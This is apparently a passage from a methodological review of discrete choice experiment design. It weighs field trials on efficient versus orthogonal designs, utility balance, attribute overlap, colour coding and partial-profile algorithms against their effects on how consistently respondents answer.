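The best-known evidence that efficient designs lower response efficiency comes from 44 experiments by Louviere and colleagues, in which people answered less consistently as statistical efficiency rose. The effect held regardless of the number of attributes, so it did not arise merely because people had more to read. It also remained significant when the researchers allowed tastes to differ between people, which makes it less likely that they mistook varied tastes for noise.

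However, the result may have little to do with utility balance. Two of the researchers, Street and Burgess, usually assume that all part-worths are zero. Every pair is then expected to split 50/50, and a design becomes more efficient only if the options differ on more attributes or by larger amounts. The 44 experiments varied these same differences between levels. If the researchers measured efficiency this way, a pair of bags that differ in handle, pocket and price counts as more efficient than a pair that differ only in handle, even if everyone prefers the same bag in the first pair.

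On this reading, people answer less consistently when the options are more dissimilar. That fits Shubatt and Yang's account of trade-offs and the effect of wider levels in the yogurt survey. It does not show that a 55/45 question is harder than an 80/20 question with the same attribute differences.

The drop in consistency would also have to be large to cancel the gain. With three two-level attributes and part-worths near zero, a survey whose options always differ on all three attributes gives three times as much information about each attribute as one whose options differ on only one attribute at a time. The scale would have to fall by more than 42% for the simpler survey to do better.

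### Close questions about treatment and health

Viney, Savage and Louviere (2005), in *Empirical investigation of experimental design properties of discrete choice experiments*, tested balance more directly. They asked respondents to choose between treatment and no treatment for a hypothetical condition. Each option had its own three attributes, each with four levels. They paired the options in three ways: with a standard orthogonal design, at random, and so that the two options had similar utilities and neither was better in every respect.

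The estimated part-worths were the same under all three designs, but answers to the utility-balanced questions were more variable. This supports the critics' claim that closeness in utility itself makes people's answers noisier. Added noise is the least harmful form of the problem, because the ratios between part-worths stay the same and a larger sample can make up for the lost precision.

*Using Discrete Choice Experiments with duration to model EQ-5D-5L health state preferences* (Mulhern, Bansback and colleagues, 2017) found more serious damage in a larger survey of 2,002 people in the UK. The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions, such as mobility and pain, with five levels from no problems to extreme ones. Health economists need a value for each combination, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. In each of ten questions, respondents chose between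 two lives, each spent in a given state of health for six months to ten years, followed by death. Dividing the part-worth of a health problem by the part-worth of a year in full health gives the value of that problem on this scale, so length of life plays the role that price plays in a study of willingness to pay.

The researchers compared three designs, each with 120 pairs. They built two by searching for a low D-error, one with zero priors and the other using part-worths from an earlier British survey of 1,799 people as priors. For the third, they paired health states first and then chose the lengths of life so that the predicted split, based on the earlier part-worths, was 70/30. This is Kanninen's method, with length of life as the adjustable attribute.

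| | Zero priors | Priors from earlier survey | 70/30 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 802 | 800 | 400 |
| Standard errors of the health values | 0.021–0.025 | 0.039–0.049 | 0.021–0.026 |
| Estimated scale | middle | lowest | highest |

The design with informed priors had standard errors about twice as large as the one with zero priors, although it should have been the more precise of the two that the search produced. It would need nearly four times as many respondents to match the zero-prior design's precision. Its pairs were also closer to ties. The more popular option got less than 60% of the choices in 40% of them, whereas the pairs in the zero-prior design were spread fairly evenly from near ties to near unanimity. Some of its estimates made no sense, such as a positive value for slight pain, although they were not significantly different from zero. About 3% of people dropped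 out of the harder survey, the same as for the other one.

Noisier answers are probably not the only cause. The search minimised the D-error of the part-worths, but the standard errors in the table are for ratios of part-worths, and a design that is good for one can be poor for the other. The earlier survey's respondents may also have had different preferences, as Mulhern and colleagues acknowledge. A test rejected the hypothesis that the three groups shared the same part-worths after allowing for different scales (the statistic was 135, and the threshold for significance was about 56). The value of the worst possible health state was −0.71 with zero priors and −0.85 with informed ones. The ranking of the scales assumes that the groups had the same preferences, so it is only a rough guide.

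The 70/30 design matched the precision of the zero-prior design with half the respondents. Its questions were easier than planned, and in the largest group of pairs more than 80% of people chose the favourite. With about 20 parameters, the best split calculated at constant scale is near 61/39, although for a tidier design than this one. The success of the easier questions therefore suggests that designers who expect careless answers to close questions should aim for a more lopsided split than the calculated one.

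### Flights to Barcelona

Few field tests compare efficient designs with easier ones, and researchers often choose a design out of habit. In *Experimental Design Influences on Stated Choice Outputs*, Bliemer, Rose and Beelaerts van Blokland found 61 choice experiments in five transport journals between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 66% used orthogonal designs and 20% used D-efficient ones.

They ran their own comparison with 618 Dutch respondents, who imagined a holiday trip from Amsterdam to Barcelona. Each person answered six questions, each offering five plane tickets. The tickets differed in airline, price, departure time, transfer time and the cost and length of the journey from the airport to the city. One group saw questions from an orthogonal design with 108 choice sets. The other two groups saw D-efficient designs, with 108 and 18 choice sets, which the researchers built using a distribution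 of part-worths from a pilot study of 36 people.

The efficient designs had D-errors 17% and 19% lower than the orthogonal one. For most coefficients, the orthogonal design needed 16–61% more respondents than the smaller efficient design to reach significance. Bliemer and colleagues tested for a difference in scale between the groups and found no sign of one. They recommend efficient designs for studies likely to have small samples.

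The part-worths weaken this conclusion. The last two rows of the table use the published coefficients to calculate what people would pay.

| | Orthogonal, 108 sets | Efficient, 108 sets | Efficient, 18 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 206 | 208 | 204 |
| D-error per respondent | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| Part-worth of €1 on the ticket | −0.035 | −0.023 | −0.021 |
| Part-worth of a minute's transfer | −0.011 | −0.015 | −0.018 |
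| Willingness to pay to avoid an hour's transfer | €19 | €39 | €51 |
| Willingness to pay to save an hour from airport to city | €21 | €16 | €17 |

The value of an hour's transfer is more than twice as high under either efficient design as under the orthogonal one. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because the orthogonal design's confidence intervals for ticket price and transfer time do not overlap with those of the efficient designs.

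This difference also undermines the test of scale, which assumes that the groups' part-worths differ, if at all, by a common factor. The effect of price fell by 40% from the first design to the last, while the effect of transfer time rose by about 60%. No common factor can describe both changes, so the test could easily miss an increase in noise.

The sample-size savings have a similar weakness. Bliemer and colleagues calculated them from each design's standard errors, but used one set of part-worths, estimated from all three groups together, for every design. Most of the part-worths estimated from the smaller efficient design alone were closer to zero than those from the orthogonal design. The orthogonal design also had better t statistics for seven of the eleven coefficients, with almost the same number of people. Apart from the strong effect of transfer time, this pattern would be expected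 if the efficient questions drew noisier answers, but different preferences in the two groups or a poor model could also have caused it.

Bliemer and colleagues also found that the t statistics in the survey came close to those theory predicts for each design. This is a useful check on the information formula, but they made the predictions with part-worths from the same survey. Before the survey, a designer has only the pilot estimates, and here the pilot put the effect of transfer time at −0.006 a minute, less than half of the final −0.015.

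They offer two guesses about why the part-worths differ. The orthogonal design contained several questions with one clearly superior ticket. People answer such questions with unusual consistency, which may inflate the design's part-worths. The difference may also arise because the orthogonal design, unlike the efficient ones, paired every departure time equally often with every transfer time. They call for urgent research on whether efficient designs bias part-worths.

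They also describe a survey in Atlanta by Hess and colleagues, who found that an efficient design was only marginally better than an orthogonal one. The way the researchers distributed the questions mattered more. The estimates were significantly worse when they drew each person's questions at random instead of assigning fixed blocks.

### Easy questions that drew noisy answers

In the parking survey by Toner and colleagues, more lopsided questions produced less consistent answers, contrary to what the critics' argument implies. In 1996, staff at the University of Leeds chose between pairs of parking options that differed in yearly permit cost, the time to find a space and the walk to work. Of these, 121 people answered nine questions from an orthogonal design, and 152 answered nine from a new design that aimed at a 92/8 split. In theory, the new design improved the precision of the part-worths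 about as much as quadrupling the sample would.

| | Search time | Walking time | Permit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-worth, orthogonal design | −0.590 | −0.278 | −0.070 |
| Part-worth, new design | −0.177 | −0.115 | −0.026 |
| Predicted gain in t statistic | 100% | 106% | 48% |
| Actual gain, adjusted for sample size | 24% | 47% | 4% |

All three part-worths were only 30% to 41% as large in the new design as in the orthogonal design, which suggests that the scale fell by almost two thirds. The questions were therefore much less lopsided than planned. At the estimated part-worths, the favourite's average share of choices was about 76% in the new design and 79% in the orthogonal design.

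Toner and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The new design used awkward numbers, such as permits that differed by £101 or £43 a year, and some differences were so extreme that people may not have taken the questions seriously. Dissimilarity between the options could also explain the result, since creating a large utility gap while varying every attribute requires large differences in both directions. For example, one question offered a £98 saving and a 19-minute shorter walk in exchange for 14 more minutes of searching.

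The new design did better despite the loss of scale. The simple formula would have predicted the opposite, because 0.36 squared is only 0.13, which would have more than cancelled a fourfold advantage in information. But an ideal 92/8 question keeps about 35% of its information when the scale falls that far, so the fourfold advantage shrinks to 1.4 times. That raises the t statistic by about 18%, which is within the range that Toner and colleagues observed.

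The ratios agreed more closely across designs than in the airline study. The estimated value of searching one minute less each day was £8.38 a year under the orthogonal design and £6.79 under the new design. For walking, the values were £3.95 and £4.39. The gap for search time is a little more than twice its standard error if we treat all the answers as independent, but that assumption makes the gap look more certain than it is. The values were more precise under the new design, with t statistics 33% and 55% higher after adjusting for sample size.

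### Answers that are too predictable

Designs may also affect whether people use shortcuts, which can make their answers more consistent. In *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*, Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016) looked for people whose answers were perfectly predictable, meaning that some set of part-worths explains all their choices without error.

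A person who always takes the cheapest bag is perfectly predictable, but so are many people who answer at random. Suppose there are four bags, with or without a handle and at a high or a low price, and a survey asks about these pairs:

- plain and expensive against plain and cheap
- plain and expensive against expensive with a handle
- plain and expensive against cheap with a handle
- plain and cheap against expensive with a handle

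Eight of the 16 possible patterns of answers can each be fitted perfectly by some set of part-worths, if we allow people to dislike handles or low prices. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer therefore has a one in two chance of looking perfectly consistent. If the survey asks about all six pairs, the chance falls to one in eight. Ribeiro and colleagues had to correct for this before they could attribute predictable answers to behaviour.

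Four surveys of Australians, about carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizza, tested 130 designs in all, with roughly 50 people randomly assigned to each. For every design, simulations of respondents who chose at random estimated how many would be perfectly predictable by chance. Real answers were more predictable when the options in a choice set differed on more attributes, and in the carbon and solar surveys this remained true after correcting for chance. After the correction, the type of design, such as Street and Burgess's or a random one, mostly no longer mattered.

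Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that some designs make it easier to choose on one or two attribute levels. Many efficient designs have minimal overlap, meaning that the options in a question share as few levels as possible. If the four pizzas in every question have different prices, one is always the cheapest, and a respondent can answer the whole survey by looking only for that one. Louviere earlier noticed that many people in such surveys always chose according to a single level, and that others never chose an option with a particular level, such as the highest price.

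However, the correction assumes that people have no preferences. When two options differ on more attributes, the utility gap between them also tends to be larger, so even a careful respondent with a constant scale will answer more predictably. In the same paper's simulations of four pairs like those above, 53% of simulated people were perfectly predictable when the noise was large relative to their preferences, and 99% were when it was small. The extra predictability in the carbon and solar surveys may therefore come partly from large utility gaps rather than shortcuts.

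The British health survey has a similar ambiguity. With zero priors, 16% of respondents chose the longer life every time the two lengths differed, compared with 8.5% with informed priors and 9.5% in the 70/30 design. Chance may explain part of this gap, because each person in the zero-prior group saw only about 5.7 pairs with different lengths, fewer than in the other groups. If we treat each answer as an independent draw with the group's average share of longer-life choices, about 7% of respondents would choose the longer life every time by chance with zero priors, 1% with informed priors and 2% in the 70/30 design. Subtracting these shares leaves 7–9% in all three groups, so the designs may have had little effect on how many people really ignored health.

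Predictable answers can be compatible with the 44 experiments, in which efficient designs made people less consistent, if different people use different shortcuts. Suppose one bag is cheaper and the other has a handle and a pocket. If half the respondents always take the cheaper bag and half always take the better-equipped one, each person is predictable, but the group splits 50/50, and the split counts as noise in a model that assumes everyone has the same tastes. Louviere and colleagues did allow for varied tastes, so shortcuts are unlikely to explain their whole result.

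### Why the trials disagree

The four trials that compared designs head to head, and reported the effect on both scale and part-worths, do not give a single answer.

| Trial | Aim of the tested design | Scale relative to the comparison design | Ratios between part-worths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viney and colleagues | similar utilities, no dominated option | lower | same |
| Mulhern and colleagues, informed priors | low D-error | lower | different |
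| Bliemer and colleagues | low D-error | no difference found | different for transfer time |
| Toner and colleagues | 92/8 split | about a third | similar for walking, 19% lower for searching |

In the field tests where the design clearly produced many close questions, as in the treatment survey and the health survey with informed priors, people answered less consistently. The results differ for designs that are efficient for other reasons. A search for a low D-error may leave large utility gaps in place, and Toner and colleagues avoided close questions on purpose, so a general conclusion about "efficient designs" combines several different treatments.

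The comparison designs also differ. An orthogonal design often includes questions where one option is better in every respect. People answer these almost without error, which raises the estimated scale of the whole survey. Removing them, as Viney and colleagues did in the balanced design, should lower the scale even if the remaining questions are no harder than before.

Each of these trials also used only one or two designs of each type, and designs of the same type can perform very differently. Carson and colleagues showed this when they criticized a simulation by Lusk and Norwood, who had concluded that random designs gave more precise estimates than conventional ones. Lusk and Norwood drew a new random design in each of 500 runs and averaged the results, but a researcher usually runs one survey with one design. Carson and colleagues repeated the simulation with single random designs and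 a true willingness to pay of 2. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.38 with the conventional design and 0.41, 0.35 and 0.52 with three random ones. With the worst random design, 4.6% of estimates were above 3, compared with 1.4% for the conventional design.

Different designs can produce different part-worths even when everyone answers carefully. In another of Carson and colleagues' simulations, the attributes affected each other's value, but the design could estimate only the separate effect of each one. It mixed the effect of one attribute with that of a combination of two others, so the estimate for that attribute was 0.15 when the true value was 0.50. A design that included every combination gave an estimate of 0.51. Two surveys with different designs could therefore give different values for an hour's transfer even if their respondents had identical preferences and made errors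 of the same size. Simulations like these reveal such flaws, but they cannot show whether close questions make people's answers noisier, because the researcher sets the size of the errors in advance.

The parking survey had the same problem, because it used one design to represent a whole type. With their attribute levels, Toner and colleagues could have used any of six orthogonal designs, and the one they used was about third best for estimating the values of time. The design that looked best for the part-worths was the worst of the six for those values. Choosing a different one of the six would have changed the new design's apparent gain, even with the same staff and car parks.

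## Easier tasks through attribute overlap and partial profiles

The field trials compared whole designs, which differ in many ways at once. A more direct way to make a question easier is to let its options differ on fewer attributes. The researcher can give the options the same level of some attributes, which is called attribute overlap, or leave those attributes out of the question. Either change produces a partial profile and loses information, because people's answers cannot depend on an attribute that is the same for every option.

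### One question in three forms

The original laptop bag question can take all three forms. The table uses the formula p(1−p)d² with Hauser's part-worths and a scale of 1.

| | All attributes differ | Pocket made equal | Pocket left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag A | handle, pocket, $100 | handle, pocket, $100 | handle, $100 |
| Bag B | no handle, no pocket, $75 | no handle, pocket, $75 | no handle, $75 |
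| Share choosing Bag B | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| Information about the handle | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Information about the pocket | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Entries to read | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Entries that differ | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The last two forms are identical in the logit model if respondents assume that the bags are the same on every attribute the question omits.

Making the pocket equal removes all the information about the pocket and more than half of the information about the handle. The pocket had made up for part of Bag A's higher price, so without it Bag B is favored more strongly. The researcher can reduce this imbalance by cutting the price of Bag A to $90, which changes the split to 73/27 and raises the information about the handle to 0.197, nearly twice as much as in the original question. The information about price falls from 0.105 to 0.071 because the price gap is smaller.

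With overlap, the respondent weighs the saving against one feature instead of two. This raises Shubatt and Yang's ratio, which is higher for easier comparisons, from 0.25 to 0.43. But if the researcher also cuts the price to $90 to rebalance the question, the ratio falls to 0.20 and the question may become hard again.

Leaving attributes out also gives respondents less to read, which matters more in long questions. Chrzan and Orme (2000), in *An Overview and Comparison of Design Strategies for Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, show a question about three vacuum cleaners with ten attributes each, or 30 entries. Their partial-profile version keeps only the brand, motor power and edge cleaner, which leaves nine entries.

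The information lost by holding attributes equal is easiest to calculate when part-worths are close to zero, so that every question splits people evenly. The information about an attribute is then proportional to the number of questions in which it varies. If a survey holds three of five attributes equal in each question, every attribute varies in two questions out of five. The researcher gets 40% of the information that a survey varying all five would provide, and needs 2.5 times as many respondents unless people answer more consistently. The scale parameter, which reflects that consistency, would have to rise by 58% to make up for the loss.

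### A randomised trial of overlap and colour

In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) tested this claim with 3,320 Dutch adults, whom they recruited online and randomly assigned to five versions of a survey. In each of 21 questions, respondents chose which of two health states they preferred, based on the five dimensions of the EQ-5D-5L. In the versions with overlap, three of the five dimensions had the same level in both states.

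The versions also differed in their use of colour. One scheme used shades of purple, with darker shades for worse problems. Another highlighted the rows where the two states differed, which is only useful when some rows match.

| Version | Dropout during the choices | Relative scale | "I could easily choose" (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, no colour | 13.7% | 0.75 | 3.9 |
| No overlap, purple shades | 9.8% | 0.76 | 4.1 |
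| Overlap, no colour | 9.6% | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| Overlap, highlighting | 8.2% | 1.23 | 4.2 |
| Overlap, purple shades | 7.3% | 1.25 | 4.4 |

Jonker and colleagues found that overlap alone raised the scale, a measure of choice consistency, by 33%. Shades of purple alone did not improve consistency, but adding them to overlap raised it by a further 25%. This is probably because colour makes matching rows easy to spot, which helps most when there are matching rows to skip.

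People's own ratings changed less. With overlap, they found it easier to spot differences (5.4 against 5.0) and to choose, and they agreed less often that there were too many questions. These changes were at most half a point on a seven-point scale. Colour hardly affected the ratings of difficulty, but people who saw it found the survey somewhat more interesting.

Without overlap, people's first three answers were 17–20% less consistent than their answers on average. With overlap, there was no sign of this warm-up period. None of the five versions showed fatigue, even after 21 questions, so there was none for overlap to reduce. Jonker and colleagues suggest that the few background questions they placed after the seventh and fourteenth choices may have helped prevent fatigue.

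In a separate analysis of attribute non-attendance, the same researchers estimated that respondents attended on average to only two of the five attributes without overlap or colour, three with either aid alone, and four with both. The result for colour alone is hard to reconcile with the scale estimates. If purple shades made people consider an extra attribute, their answers should also have looked more consistent in a model that does not allow for ignored attributes, but the scale stayed at 0.76. The evidence that overlap improves attendance is firmer because both analyses agree.

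Lower dropout matters partly because it affects who stays in the sample. Those who left were older and less educated on average, and more than half of those who left during the choices did so in the first three questions. The benefit may be smaller in other panels. Only 1% of respondents in a Dutch academic panel that paid several euros per survey dropped out of a similar survey with 28 questions, overlap and purple shades. Jonker and colleagues paid less than one euro and suspect that overlap helps most in commercial panels like theirs.

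### Does the gain in consistency cover the loss?

When choices are close to even, information grows with the square of the scale. The trial's results can therefore be set against the 60% loss from holding three of five attributes equal:

- Overlap alone leaves 0.4 × (1.00/0.75)² = 71% of the original information, so it costs more than it gains.
- Overlap with highlighting gives 108%.
- Overlap with purple shades gives 111%.

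By this estimate, using overlap without colour requires about 40% more people for the same precision, while adding colour requires slightly fewer. The scales are uncertain enough that the true effect of overlap with purple shades could be anything from a small loss to a gain of about a third. Counting the people who would otherwise have dropped out adds about 7% to the gain.

The calculation is rough because many of the health part-worths were far from zero. When preferences are strong, options that differ on all five attributes often have large utility gaps. Overlap narrows those gaps, so the loss is probably less than 60%. But a higher scale also makes answers to lopsided questions more predictable, so information grows by less than the square of the scale.

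Jonker and colleagues suspect that three equal attributes were too many and that an intermediate number would be better. The last column of the table shows why this is plausible, under the simple assumption that each equal attribute contributes a third of the 67% gain in scale they found with overlap and purple shades.

| Equal attributes, out of five | Information at constant scale | Rise in scale needed to break even | Information if scale rises in proportion |
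|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 12% | 120% |
| 2 | 60% | 29% | 125% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 111% |

Under this assumption, two equal attributes would be best, though one would be almost as good. The trial tested only zero and three equal attributes, so it cannot confirm this pattern.

Milder overlap is common in market research. Sawtooth's software offers a "balanced overlap" method that allows some matching levels, and a random method that allows more. For three products with four attributes, Chrzan and Orme found that these methods were 86% and 68% as efficient as a design with minimal overlap. Scale would have to rise by 8% and 21%, respectively, to compensate. *Client preferences for HIV Care Coordination Program features in New York City* reports a similar loss for balanced overlap, which was 88% efficient. The researchers accepted this loss because overlap makes it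 easier to study how attributes affect each other's value.

With these methods, the number of matching attributes changes from question to question, so some questions are easier than others. If the scale varies with that number, estimates of willingness to pay can be biased, as in the earlier example of the handle. The methods' efficiency scores do not reflect this problem. Jonker and colleagues avoided it by holding exactly three attributes equal in every question.

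### Other tests of overlap

*An experiment on simplifying conjoint analysis designs for measuring preferences* (Maddala, Phillips and Johnson, 2003) tested overlap much earlier, in a survey about HIV tests. Its 353 respondents each received one of two designs with six attributes. In one design, all six varied in every question, and in the other, an average of two were equal. Overlap did not significantly improve consistency, perceived difficulty, fatigue or efficiency, although several results were in the expected direction. With two of the six attributes equal, the scale would have had to rise by 22% to make up for the lost information. An experiment this small could easily miss a moderate improvement, so it does not contradict the Dutch trial.

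Johnson, Ozdemir and Phillips (2010), in *Effects of simplifying choice tasks on estimates of taste heterogeneity*, also compared two designs for a choice experiment on HIV tests, but their conclusion was less favourable to overlap. The statistical gains of the design with minimal overlap more than made up for any extra error in people's answers, which agrees with the estimate above for overlap without colour. The two HIV papers share two authors and a subject, so they are not fully independent evidence.

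Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) report the newest large test in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*. They asked 1,432 Australians 21 questions each about pairs of EQ-5D-5L health states. They used four methods to build designs, each in one version without overlap and one with two of the five attributes equal, and randomly assigned people to the eight designs. All the designs assumed part-worths of zero. They then used a latent-class model to estimate which attributes people had ignored. The table shows the estimates without and then with overlap. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published class sizes.

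| How the design was built | Attended to all five | Attended to none | Average number attended to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street and Burgess's method | 28% → 31% | 15% → 22% | 2.2 → 3.2 |
| Ngene software | 25% → 54% | 9% → 23% | 2.6 → 3.4 |
| SAS software | 22% → 49% | 12% → 18% | 2.3 → 3.5 |
| Bayesian D-efficient search | 23% → 28% | 18% → 14% | 2.7 → 3.0 |

The average number of attributes people attended to rose with every method, from about 2.5 to 3.3 overall, close to the Dutch result for overlap without colour. The share of people who attended to none also rose in three of the four comparisons. Easier questions therefore helped many people consider every attribute, but more people also seemed to answer at random.

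The model may exaggerate non-attendance, because such models can classify an unimportant attribute as an ignored one. Still, the people it classified as attending to nothing typically spent 3.2 minutes on the 21 questions, or about nine seconds each, compared with 6.3 minutes for those it classified as attending to everything. With only about 180 people per design, the differences between construction methods are less certain than the overall effect of overlap.

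Jiang and colleagues confirmed the gain in attendance but did not test the gain in consistency, because they did not estimate the scale. Sawtooth Software's *How to Level Up Your Next Conjoint Analysis Project* (2025) reports that Chrzan and Yardley found both gains in 2024, with respondents attending to more attributes and answering with less error. The article gives no figures, and Sawtooth has an interest in the result because its software can build such designs.

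### When one attribute decides everything

Overlap can also help with the dominant-attribute problem, in which people decide on a single attribute. Suppose a buyer always takes the cheaper bag. If prices differ in all twelve questions of a survey, the answers show that price matters most to the buyer but give no information about their preferences for handles or pockets. If prices are equal in four of the questions, the buyer has to choose on something else, and those four answers can show whether they prefer a handle to a pocket.

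Kessels, Jones and Goos (2012), in *A comparison of partial profile designs for discrete choice experiments*, regard the dominant-attribute problem as a stronger reason for partial profiles than the effort of reading many attributes. Researchers disagree about how much that effort matters. Louviere has argued that people cope with plenty of information in everyday life, as when they choose a breakfast cereal in a supermarket. The dominant-attribute problem can arise even with three attributes, so the case for overlap does not depend on who is right.

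The problem appears to be common in the Australian data. Without overlap, the model assigned 22–45% of respondents, depending on the design, to classes of people who considered only one attribute. With overlap, only one of the four designs still had such a class, and it contained 8% of respondents. Jiang and colleagues dropped classes estimated to contain less than 5% of respondents, so the other designs may also have had a few people who considered only one attribute.

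Some of these people probably began to weigh the other attributes. Others may have guessed whenever their dominant attribute was tied, which could help explain why the share of people attending to nothing rose. A tie on the dominant attribute prevents people from choosing by it, but does not ensure that they consider the others.

Overlap also cannot measure a dollar value that a person does not have. A buyer who always takes the cheaper bag may choose the one with a handle when prices are equal, but never pays more for it. The researcher then knows only that the handle is worth less to this buyer than the smallest price gap in the survey. If the researcher pools these answers with those of people who do make trade-offs, the model may predict that the buyer would pay extra for a handle. A forecast for a market in which prices always differ would then be wrong, even though the survey collected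 more information about handles.

### How researchers build partial-profile designs

Designing a partial-profile question requires deciding which attributes vary and which levels they take. Kessels and colleagues make these decisions one after the other. They applied the method to JMP, a statistics program whose developers wanted to know how users liked its graphs to look. Respondents saw two displays at a time and chose the one they preferred. The displays had seven attributes, such as the background colour and the frame around the graph, and three of them varied in each question.

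To choose the varying attributes, they start from an idea that Green proposed in 1974. With seven attributes, A to G, the researcher can write seven questions as follows:

| Question | Attributes that vary |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D |
| 2 | B, C, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |
| 4 | D, E, G |
| 5 | E, F, A |
| 6 | F, G, B |
| 7 | G, A, C |

Every attribute varies in three questions, and each of the 21 pairs of attributes varies together exactly once. People therefore have to trade every attribute against every other. Statisticians call this arrangement a balanced incomplete block design.

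Perfectly balanced arrangements exist only for certain numbers of questions and attributes. The JMP team wanted 120 questions, split into eight surveys of 15. With three attributes varying in each question, there are 360 places to fill, which cannot be divided equally among seven attributes. Kessels and colleagues therefore search by computer for the arrangement closest to perfect balance. They minimise the D-error of an auxiliary problem in which the questions are blocks and the attributes are treatments, because a perfectly balanced arrangement, when one exists, is the best solution to that problem.

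Varying every attribute equally often is not always best, because an attribute with five levels has four part-worths to estimate, while an attribute with two levels has one. Kessels and colleagues offer a version of the balanced method that gives more weight to attributes with more levels. In an example with 15 questions, each varying four of six attributes, the balanced method varies each attribute in ten questions, but the weighted version varies the five-level attribute in all 15.

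The computer then sets the levels:

1. Give the constant attributes any level, since their levels do not affect the information if attributes do not change each other's value.
2. Give the varying attributes random levels.
3. Take one level at a time, try every alternative, and keep the one that gives the most information, averaged over a prior distribution of part-worths.
4. Go through the design repeatedly, then start again from other random levels and keep the best result.

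Kessels and colleagues required the varying attributes in partial profiles to differ between the options. Without this rule, the search sometimes makes an extra attribute equal, because this can bring the options closer in utility. Even their full-profile design, built with a non-zero prior, had a matching attribute in seven of its 15 questions. They forbid extra matches in partial profiles because a question with fewer differences would be easier, and the error variance would then probably differ between questions. The rule usually reduces efficiency very little.

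Palhazi Cuervo, Kessels and colleagues (2015) later criticised this two-stage method in *An integrated algorithm for the optimal design of stated choice experiments*. The method fixes which attributes are constant before searching for the best levels, and a different choice of constant attributes might have allowed better levels. The first stage also ignores the prior, so it cannot account for the fact that an attribute should vary more often when the researcher is much less sure about it than about another.

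Their one-stage algorithm reconsiders the constant attributes during the search:

1. Start with constant attributes and levels chosen at random.
2. In the first question, let one constant attribute vary and find good levels for it.
3. Try making each varying attribute constant in turn, and keep the choice that gives the most information. Do the same for the question's other constant attributes.
4. Improve the levels of all the varying attributes in that question.
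5. Go on to the next question, and repeat the whole process until nothing improves.
6. Start again from other random designs and keep the best.

A comparison of one-stage and two-stage designs used 50 problems with pairs of options and zero part-worths, for which Großmann and colleagues had already derived the best designs mathematically. The two-stage designs averaged 97.5% of the optimal efficiency, and the one-stage designs 99.96%. The one-stage search found the best design for 28 of the 50 problems and never fell more than 0.44% short of the optimal efficiency. A slower version, which re-optimises the whole survey after each trial change, found the best design for 49 problems but took about a minute per start instead of a tenth of a second.

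The improvement is worth having because it involves no trade-off, but on average it reduces the number of respondents needed by only about 2.5%. In the worst case for the two-stage method, the reduction was about 12%. The number of attributes held constant matters more, since by the earlier estimate each additional one removes a fifth of the information in a five-attribute survey.

Researchers may have little choice but to use partial profiles when there are too many attributes for one question. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* identified 14 attributes and used a design that shows four at a time. Each attribute then appears in about 29% of questions, so if people could answer 14-attribute questions equally well, the survey would need about 3.5 times as many answers as one that showed all 14. The shorter questions need fewer answers only if showing all 14 attributes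 would reduce the scale by more than about 47%.

*The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* describes a compromise for a lung disease survey with 15 attributes. Every question covers all the attributes, but the researchers group them into domains, such as physical limitations, and "fold in" some of them. Within a folded-in domain, a patient has the same level of every problem, such as moderate limitations in everything, so the respondent can judge the domain as a whole. Unlike a constant attribute, a folded-in domain can still differ between the two patients, so the answer gives information about the value of the whole domain, but not about how that value is divided among its attributes.

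### What people assume about missing attributes

Leaving an attribute out is riskier than making it equal across the options, because respondents may make their own assumptions about it, as when they imagined that the $100 bag was sturdier in the earlier example. If a question left out the pocket and respondents assumed that only the $100 bag had one, the estimated value of the handle would rise from $10 to $12.50.

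Kessels and colleagues say that researchers can drop the constant attributes if these do not affect how people value the others. They add that showing them is often better and sometimes unavoidable. In the JMP example, every graph must have some background colour. They also cite Dellaert and colleagues, who warn that estimates may not reflect real choices if people never see the constant attributes.

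*Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* asked patients to compare three treatments on five of eight attributes in each question. The survey listed the other three attributes above the question, at the same level for every treatment, such as a 0% risk of stroke. Patients did not have to compare these attributes and had no reason to guess that the treatments differed on them. Their answers could still depend on the levels chosen for these attributes. A patient might worry less about nausea when the risk of stroke is zero than when it is high, and the usual model, which adds up separate part-worths, does not account for this.

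Varying the levels of the equal attributes across pairs reduces this risk. In *Does context matter?*, a survey about health states for people near the end of life, the options in each pair differed on three of the five attributes and were equal on the other two. The survey used nine combinations of levels for the two equal attributes so that the results would not depend on a single combination. The logit model treats all nine as equally informative.

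### Changes in the part-worths

Overlap can also change what people appear to value. Maddala and colleagues found signs that stated preferences differed between their two designs, and Johnson and colleagues found that personal characteristics had different effects on willingness to pay. In the Dutch trial, overlap reduced the weight people put on the first and last attributes. Jonker and colleagues consider this an improvement, because people tend to notice the ends of a list most, and how much they value walking relative to sleeping should not depend on the order of the attributes.

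Their interpretation is reasonable, but the trial cannot prove it because nobody knows the true values. The Australian results provide some support. Mobility, listed first, mattered less among people who attended to every attribute than in the whole sample, while anxiety and depression, listed last, mattered more. People who skim a list may therefore neglect the end of it, contrary to the idea that they notice both ends.

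Jonker and colleagues assumed the same average preferences in all five versions, so their estimates of scale become less certain if overlap changes the ratios between part-worths. When they checked this by letting preferences differ between versions, the results for consistency hardly changed.

Purple shades widened the gap between "slight" and "moderate" problems, two labels that Dutch respondents find hard to tell apart. Highlighting made people put less weight on moderate problems and more on extreme ones, a shift that did not correct any obvious error. Purple shades also suit only attributes whose levels have a natural order, such as price or risk, but not brand.

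*Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* (2026) reports interviews with Australian adults. The shades helped people find matching attributes, but some compared or counted the colours instead of reading the text. Several overlooked that the two lives differed in length, possibly because that row had no colour. Counting dark squares produces consistent answers, so this shortcut could explain part of the rise in scale with purple shades. This concern applies less to highlighting, which marks only where the options differ and raised the scale almost as much.

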